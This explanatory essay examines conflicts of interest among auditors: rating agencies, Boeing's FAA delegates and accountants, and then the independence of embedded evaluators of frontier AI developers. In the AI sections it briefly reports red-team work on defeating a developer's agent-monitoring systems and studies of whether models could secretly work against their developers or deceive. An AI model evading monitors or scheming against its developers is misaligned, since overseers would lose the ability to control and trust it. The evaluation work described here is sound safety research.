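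Later evidence from two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues fits this explanation. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged issuers probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied how one agency rated complex bundles of debt. One of its teams dealt with new business and another monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Separating the people who judge from the people who sell may therefore help even within one firm.

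The harm can be very large. According to the US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Conflicts of interest were one cause, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

An issuer can get an inflated rating even when every agency gives its honest opinion. Suppose three agencies each have a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly giving a weak bond the top rating. If the issuer can get a preliminary opinion from all three and pay only for the one it likes, its chance of getting at least one top rating is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, provided the errors are independent. In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the main agencies that they would charge for preliminary opinions up front. That gave agencies less reason to please the issuer,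 but the issuer could still choose which ratings to use.

Investors can also want inflated ratings. A pension fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, for example, might welcome a generous rating on a bond with a high return. Getting a second opinion may help more than finding an unbiased payer. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of companies became more informative after Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies.

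### Boeing's inspectors

An inspector acting for the government can be paid by the company being inspected. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that new aircraft are safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees once reported mainly to the FAA. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer selects and manages them. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

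The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result potentially catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives, which published its investigation in 2020, found that several of the employees who represented the FAA had known about the test. It found no sign that any of them had told the agency, and the rules didn't clearly require them to.

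The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the FAA's representatives who answered it, 39 per cent said they perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. The survey shows that many of these representatives noticed the conflict themselves, unlike the advisers in the company valuations, who underestimated how much their role had influenced them. It doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision, and there is no similar survey of government inspectors.

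Other failures contributed to the crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots, who were not among the inspectors, had deceived the FAA about the software. An agency that relies on a company for information can be misled no matter who pays its inspectors.

Defenders of the system argue that replacing it would be expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of the work itself. The manufacturer's engineers may also understand the plane better than anyone the FAA could hire. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve individual inspectors and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Boeing also reorganised how the inspectors are managed. In 2024 an expert panel reported that the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly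 through decisions about pay and layoffs.

### Does consulting corrupt the audit?

Research is mixed on whether consulting fees compromise auditors, though the danger seemed obvious after Enron. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to show signs of managed profits, such as just meeting analysts' forecasts. Other researchers found that this result depended on how they measured the fees and the profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied struggling companies and found that auditors with larger consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

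Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts, using fee data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley ban. They found no clear link between corrections and fees for two of the banned services, designing financial systems and running internal audits. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections. The auditor may have learned more about the business from the tax work, or careful companies may buy more tax advice.

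None of these studies assigned fees at random, and a company that wants a compliant auditor can offer favours that don't appear in its accounts. Finding no link between consulting fees and bad audits also doesn't show that money is harmless, because auditors with low consulting fees still wanted to keep their audit clients. The ban is easier to justify in cases like Enron's internal audit, where an auditor would otherwise have to find fault with its own firm's work.

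The evidence on auditors who go to work for their clients is also mixed. Menon and Williams (2004) found more signs of managed profits at companies whose executives or directors had been partners in their audit firm. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no such pattern among companies that hired finance executives from their auditors. A one-year cooling-off period before such moves imposes little burden, but its benefits are hard to demonstrate.

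### What forced rotation costs

Making a company change its audit firm limits how close the two can become, but the new firm has to learn the business. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed the largest US audit firms. Nearly all of them expected a new auditor's first year to cost over 20 per cent more than later years. They had an interest in saying so, because forced changes would have taken away their clients.

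Italy has required large listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s, so researchers can study the effects there without relying on the industry's own estimates. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors spent about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year, and that audit quality was lower in the first three years than later on. In the United States, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years with an auditor. However, most companies in that study had changed auditors voluntarily, and a company that plans a fraud may look for a new auditor first.

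Rotating auditors can also fail to make them honest, as it did under Gujarat's old system. Plants had to change audit firms after three years, but they chose the next firm, so a firm still benefited from being known as lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work such as financial auditing, where learning the client's books takes time.

Changing the partner rather than the firm preserves more of what the firm has learned. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory partner changes in China, where they could see how often auditors made clients correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before a compulsory handover and in the successor's first year. Partners may become more careful when they know someone else will soon read their files.

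### Which rules have the best support?

The best evidence supports combining auditors assigned by an outside party, a fixed fee that covers the work, and surprise re-checks. The Gujarat study is the only randomised trial among these cases, and it measured pollution as well as paperwork. Financial auditing in South Korea, where the regulator assigns auditors to certain companies, also provides some support. Kim and Yi (2009) found fewer signs of managed profits at those companies than at ones that chose their own auditors. However, many of the companies with assigned auditors were already under suspicion, which may have made everyone more careful.

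Having a public body assign auditors should help, because auditors want to please whoever can rehire them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare oversight in nine industries. They expect auditors to be lenient if the audited company awards the next contract, and to compete on quality if a public body does. They base this on earlier research rather than measuring it, and they warn that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for example because they also work as consultants.

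Inspecting auditors and rotating audit partners come next. Both have reasonable evidence behind them, and neither forces a company to take on an auditor who doesn't know its business. The Boeing case also supports removing a company's control over its inspectors' pay and promotion, but it is a single case with a survey and no comparison group. Banning auditors from consulting has better support when the aim is to stop them from checking their own work than it does as a general rule. Forcing companies to change audit firms has the weakest case, since its drawbacks are clearer than its benefits.

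Re-checks, the part of the package that Gujarat had not adopted by 2019, can also be less informative outside pollution control. Two people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, so a large difference suggests cheating or a mistake. But accountants can honestly differ by millions on the value of an unusual asset, and a re-check then shows only that they disagree.

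## How independent are the people who now evaluate frontier AI?

People who evaluate frontier AI mostly work on terms they negotiate with the developer, which is free to turn them away. US accountants, by contrast, work under laws that define an independent auditor.

Until 2026 most outside evaluators tested models remotely before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that such tests show little about how a developer uses or monitors its own models. Some developers have therefore begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to non-public systems and staff. These evaluators can see far more than other outsiders, but they spend their days with the people whose work they judge.

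### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026 the US government announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

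Each company made four commitments: to set up an internal team that monitors model safety, to hire an external auditor, to introduce technical safety controls, and to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The accord set no dates. The companies agreed some in early December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, according to Stan:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
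- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

The accord doesn't define independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could include anyone from an accounting firm on a large contract to a charity that visits for six weeks. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met the deadline, and the accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish.

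### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

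In a larger project, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

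In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees moved into its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. This is a small favour compared with an audit fee, but METR also receives such support for other work. It lists five companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donations fund the rest of its work. A dispute with a developer would not reduce METR's revenue, but it could make METR's research more expensive and some of it impossible.

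Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the published findings. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its rivals. That is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company accelerated its research would help another do the same, but outsiders cannot check whether each redaction fits that explanation.

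Bak-Coleman pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, linking to METR's own list of disclosures. Readers can learn of the conflict from the disclosure, but not how far to correct for it, since the whole team produced the estimates. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so a job offer could have been worth a great deal.

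In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from those companies. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the standards for accountants, it would probably have to turn down the work. He also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

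Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. The operational part is harder for any embedded team to meet, because the team needs the company's laptops, desks and permission to enter the building.

Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also hired as an embedded evaluator, meets the test less well. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying for the work, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a multi-year partnership to help large companies adopt Anthropic's models. An Accenture team that embarrassed Anthropic would therefore be embarrassing a business partner, much as Arthur Andersen's auditors would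 have been if they had challenged Enron.

### OpenAI's four outside teams

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects many of the details.

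| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
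| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets more access than the agreement provides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

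It is odd to let the developer screen evaluators for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has strong reason to exclude an evaluator who works for a rival or might leak its secrets, but much less reason to exclude one who admires the company and hopes to work there.

The same problem affects cooling-off periods, which OpenAI lists among its protocols along with conflict disclosures. Charnock and colleagues recommend them mainly to protect a developer's intellectual property, since they stop an evaluator from taking what she has learned straight to a competitor. To protect her judgement, a cooling-off period has to stop her from taking a job with the company she has just evaluated. A rule that covers only competitors would leave that job open, and might make it more attractive by closing off the alternatives.

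OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, Transluce can disclose that. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors on the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, and Transluce can also take complaints to the committee.

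Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This prevents Apollo from printing one engineer's mistaken remark as fact, but Apollo may also be unable to report a serious problem that an employee describes privately. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a point and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

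Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilot programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that the access falls short, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's announcement promised only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House accord, as OpenAI claims, but not Altman's pledge, which the announcement didn't mention. He still welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it and he rates the four organisations highly. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

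### The evaluators' own standard

The evaluators have tried to set common rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum. His co-authors include Charles Foster, who works at METR. Evaluators know where the pressure on their work comes from, but also which rules they would find hard to keep.

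The parts of AEF-1 that concern conflicts of interest work like this:

- Clause 2.2 deals with control. The developer of the system must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Clause 2.4 deals with disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist asks about particular kinds.
- Item 3 of clause 2.4 covers equity. If a rival developer owns part of the evaluator, for example, the evaluator has to disclose it.
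- Item 5 covers employment. It asks whether anyone on the evaluation staff "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors.

The standard rules out evaluators that the developer controls but lets those with other conflicts of interest comply by declaring them. This makes it easy to adopt. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have all used it, and Transluce says it will use it to document the OpenAI pilot. But experiments on disclosure suggest that a declaration does little to protect readers who have no second opinion.

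A checklist also depends on what the parties make public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies AEF-1 to a dozen evaluation projects and uses visible signs to judge their independence, because the contract terms are secret.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, in an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations. According to its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), no frontier AI company should own or govern an organisation that embeds evaluators. The organisation should have no other significant business with the companies that admit it, and should refuse any reward that depends on its findings. Developers should protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and let them speak directly to the board. Funding should continue after an unflattering report.

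METR's work at Anthropic seems to meet these conditions fairly well on money but less well on publication. The letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, whereas Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

### Limits on shares and revenue

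A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes rules closer to those for accountants. Lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and audit organisations would limit how much of their revenue comes from any one client.

The independence rules are stricter for audits meant to provide more certainty. The paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from an audit with a fixed time limit to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Linking independence to these levels makes sense because an auditor has much more room to be lenient when certifying that a company isn't hiding a dangerous model than when confirming that it has published a safety policy.

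A revenue limit is difficult to apply in such a small industry. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 per cent of its revenue from each one. To meet a 10 per cent limit, it would have to find other work or funders. A limit can also fail to address the pressure on individuals, such as the partner in charge of Enron's audit.

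METR earned nothing from Anthropic, so it would pass any revenue limit. Such a limit doesn't count free tokens or access to Anthropic's secret data, which only Anthropic can provide. Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, so he knows the industry well and has an interest in seeing auditing grow.

### Jobs, donors and the next invitation

Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has studied the ties between the AI industry and academic work on it, thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of his father, who has also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. The specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal none of this, though the general duty to disclose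 conflicts might if he applied it honestly.

The clearest gap is in the employment question, which covers only current jobs. Bak-Coleman points out that disclosure rules in other fields cover a longer period. For example, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests in the previous 48 months. He gives three examples of the gap.

In the METR case, the checklist accurately recorded that nobody on the team worked for Anthropic at the same time. The question was badly drafted because it didn't cover job talks, but METR disclosed them anyway, so the case doesn't show that METR concealed anything.

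Bak-Coleman's second example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR. METR credits him in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job, and AEF-1 didn't require it to. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that Cunningham had left after complaining that OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy for the company. The case for disclosure is still sound, because readers would want to know about a possible grievance against OpenAI as much as a possible loyalty to it.

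The third is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the safety document for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested how GPT-4o and other models respond to people with mental health problems. He had already helped assess GPT-4o on OpenAI's behalf, but on a different subject, so he wasn't checking his own earlier work.

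Bak-Coleman also objects that clause 2.2 bars control only by the developer under evaluation, so Anthropic could in theory control an organisation that evaluates OpenAI. His example is Goodfire, which accepted an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now one of OpenAI's four evaluators. An investment isn't control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in *The Information* that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down. The Forum's September letter partly closes the gap in clause 2.2 by ruling out ownership by any frontier developer.

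His broadest criticism is that AEF-1 doesn't require an evaluator to reveal its donors' stakes in AI companies. His earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), maps a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this arrangement to a group called "Cleaner Futures" that monitored oil companies with money from oil investors.

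Donors' shares could affect an evaluation only if the evaluators knew about the shares and expected to lose their next grant over a harsh report. Bak-Coleman gives no example of this happening. Donors who pay for AI safety work may also care more about the danger than about their investments. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objections that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and replies that he is criticising the structure rather than anyone's intentions. METR tests its staff's conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman wants the same test applied to the whole network. Publishing donors' holdings would take little effort.

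Disclosure forms cannot deal with his last point, that evaluators depend on the developer for future access. In Tirole's terms, an invitation to come back is one more favour the developer can offer or withdraw. The Forum's conditions on retaliation address this on paper, but a company that quietly chooses another evaluator next year will be hard to catch.

The evaluators don't deny that they have ties. When Bak-Coleman published his first essay, people involved with the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest. Another defence is that few people can do the work, and many of them learned it at a developer. Anthropic puts expertise before independence in its list of what evaluators need. If evaluators first had to spend four years away from the industry, their knowledge would be badly out of date, because the field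 changes every few months.

That defence justifies having former employees on a team, but it doesn't require all of them to judge their old employer. AI evaluators could copy a rule from two American heart associations, which lets an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Bak-Coleman cites the rule because it also covers ties to a company's competitors. Under such a rule, the METR evaluator who was in job talks could have explained Anthropic's data to colleagues and left them to write the conclusions. The team would lose little expertise, but honest bias might remain, since the person with the conflict could still influence the discussion.

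### Inspectors who live near the reactor

Supporters of embedded evaluation often compare it to the oversight of US nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most sites have at least two inspectors, who work there full-time, live nearby and can go almost anywhere in the plant.

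The agency worries that its inspectors will become too close to the people they inspect, whose children may go to school with their own. It normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years, and it restricts their ownership of shares in the industry. The plants pay most of the agency's costs through compulsory fees, but can't choose the inspectors or refuse to pay after a bad report.

Federal rules give these inspectors the kind of access that Altman promised. A plant must let them in immediately and give them the same freedom of movement as its regular employees. It must also provide a free office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The table compares their position with Transluce's pilot at OpenAI:

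| | Nuclear resident inspector | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal rules | An agreement with OpenAI |
| Who approves the staff | The NRC | OpenAI |
| Time on site | Usually up to seven years | Six weeks |
| Publication | The NRC publishes most inspection reports | Transluce publishes, after OpenAI's redactions |
| If the company ignores a problem | The NRC can fine the plant or shut it down | Transluce can complain to executives and a board committee |

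Rotation would protect the independence of AI evaluators less than that of nuclear inspectors. An inspector usually arrives as a stranger and becomes attached over years, and moving her breaks that attachment. Many AI evaluators had friends at the developers before they started. If METR moved someone from Anthropic to OpenAI after a year, she might find former colleagues there too. Developers would also worry about their secrets if evaluators moved often between rivals. Rotation might become more useful if the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend keep the same people in the same office for years.

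Even with all these protections, regulators who own no shares in a plant can side with its owner. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the pressure. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and a few months earlier its staff had let the owner delay a safety inspection. The agency's inspector general concluded that the staff had done so in large part to reduce the owner's losses from an early shutdown.

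### What METR's criticism of Anthropic shows

METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of its report, where it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR used figures from that version to calculate that one measure implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

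METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from other developers gave 1.4 times. A team that wanted to support Anthropic's public wording could have chosen the 1.4 figure and defended it in good faith.

METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

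These findings are good evidence that Anthropic does not control METR, but weaker evidence that METR is not slightly lenient. Suppose a reader starts out thinking METR is equally likely to be independent, slightly lenient or completely under Anthropic's influence. Suppose also that, when criticism is due, an independent evaluator would publish it 80 per cent of the time, a lenient one 60 per cent and a controlled one 5 per cent. After one critical report, the reader should put the chances at about 55 per cent for independence, 41 per cent for leniency and 3 per cent for control.

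How much the criticism shows about METR's independence also depends on how unwelcome it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and called for the industry to slow down. METR's estimate supported his warning. Rapid progress could also appeal to investors in a company about to sell shares. The embarrassing part was that Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring account than the one it kept private. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

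Anthropic also deserves some of the credit for the publication. It could have redacted the comparison with its private report as non-public information, but it didn't. Still, an evaluator that relies on such restraint has less protection than one with a right to publish.

METR's interests could also push it the other way. It exists to inform the public about the risks of AI, and an alarming result attracts more attention and perhaps more donations than a dull one. An honest team with that mission could lean towards the higher estimate for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Developers could test for both kinds of bias by giving the same unredacted records to a second team with different funders and friends. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to embed several organisations and to let the evaluators publish where they disagree.

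## Who else could choose and pay AI auditors?

Hiring a second team of evaluators helps less if the developer chooses that team too. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to have someone else choose the auditor or bear the consequences of a mistake. The proposals differ in who selects, pays, and can dismiss the auditor, and in who loses if the auditor wrongly calls a model safe. The public could lose in every case, so the last column lists only those who take part in the audit.

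| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who loses if the auditor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit required by law | Developer | Developer | Developer | Auditor, in reputation |
| Licensed private verifier | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer; the government can also revoke the licence | Verifier, if it loses its licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premiums | Insurer | Insurer, up to the policy's limit |
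| Pooled levy | Public body | All developers, through a compulsory fee | Public body | Auditor, in future assignments |
| Government staff | Government agency | Taxpayers | Agency or ministers | Officials, in reputation |

### Audits required by law

Illinois has changed the least. In July 2026 it became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and the annual audits start in 2028.

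The developer picks the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. The audit report must list everyone who worked on it and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state has a right to see the report, but its copy may also be redacted.

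These rules would have some effect on current evaluators. For example, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic is still an investor in Goodfire, but it could audit OpenAI. The law doesn't define "financial interest", however, so it is unclear whether the term covers free tokens or a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic. The audit clause also has no cooling-off period. And even if the fee doesn't depend on this year's result, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year will still worry about how the result affects its chances.

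The audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily. But such a narrow check leaves an honest auditor less room for biased judgement, and outsiders can read the framework and see how little it promises.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets developers choose their own evaluators. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the models that pose the largest risks. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also find nobody because it offered terms that no good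 evaluator would accept.

### Licensed private verifiers

Under a more ambitious plan, the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main versions. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Under policy analyst Dean Ball's "private governance", developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

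The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Its version offers a weaker reward, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would presume that a verified company had met a heightened standard of care, but the person suing could try to prove otherwise.

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their tests faster than legislatures can update laws. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate organisations. Although they would be separate, the builder would usually still pick and pay the tester. If passing also brings legal protection, builders have even more reason to avoid a strict verifier. The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*,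 an interview with Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman, describes a race to the bottom among verifiers as one of the main problems to solve.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut is going ahead with a pilot, starting in July 2027 according to BABL AI, an AI auditing company. The state can approve up to five verifiers, and a verifier's approval will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. But the pilot covers compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a Connecticut General Assembly summary (2026), so it may reveal little about how verifiers would judge catastrophic risks.

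The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verifiers. Several of its clauses concern their independence:

- An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, and verifiers would have to report where their money comes from.
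- A verifier must report at least every six months, and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer can redact the public version, but it can't soften the findings before officials see them.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. The wording seems to allow a different verifier to do it, which would be the closest thing in the bill to the surprise re-checks in Gujarat.
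- A verifier loses its licence if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough. It can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to carry out the fix.

The developer would still hire the verifier, and the bill's section on verification has no rule about who can dismiss the verifier. The bill forbids financial interests and fees that depend on results, in wording very close to the Illinois law's, but only for a separate yearly compliance audit. It leaves such rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that it lacks "truly independent verification".

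Fathom replies that a verifier can lose its licence if its work doesn't hold up. A specialist firm could then lose its whole business, a much larger penalty than losing one client. But the government first has to discover that the work was bad. A model can be dangerous for years without causing a disaster, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build.

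The standard is also open to interpretation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model is safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether a model meets that standard, and one that hopes to keep a client could easily reach the answer the client wants. The exception that lets a verifier keep its licence creates a different problem. A cautious verifier could list every weakness it can think of so that its report covers whatever goes wrong, and the developer may then overlook the weakness that matters.

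The government may also hesitate to use the penalty. If it has licensed only three verifiers, closing one would leave some developers with only a rival's verifier to hire. The bill seems to anticipate that there will be few verifiers, because it calls for the Government Accountability Office to report every year on their number and independence.

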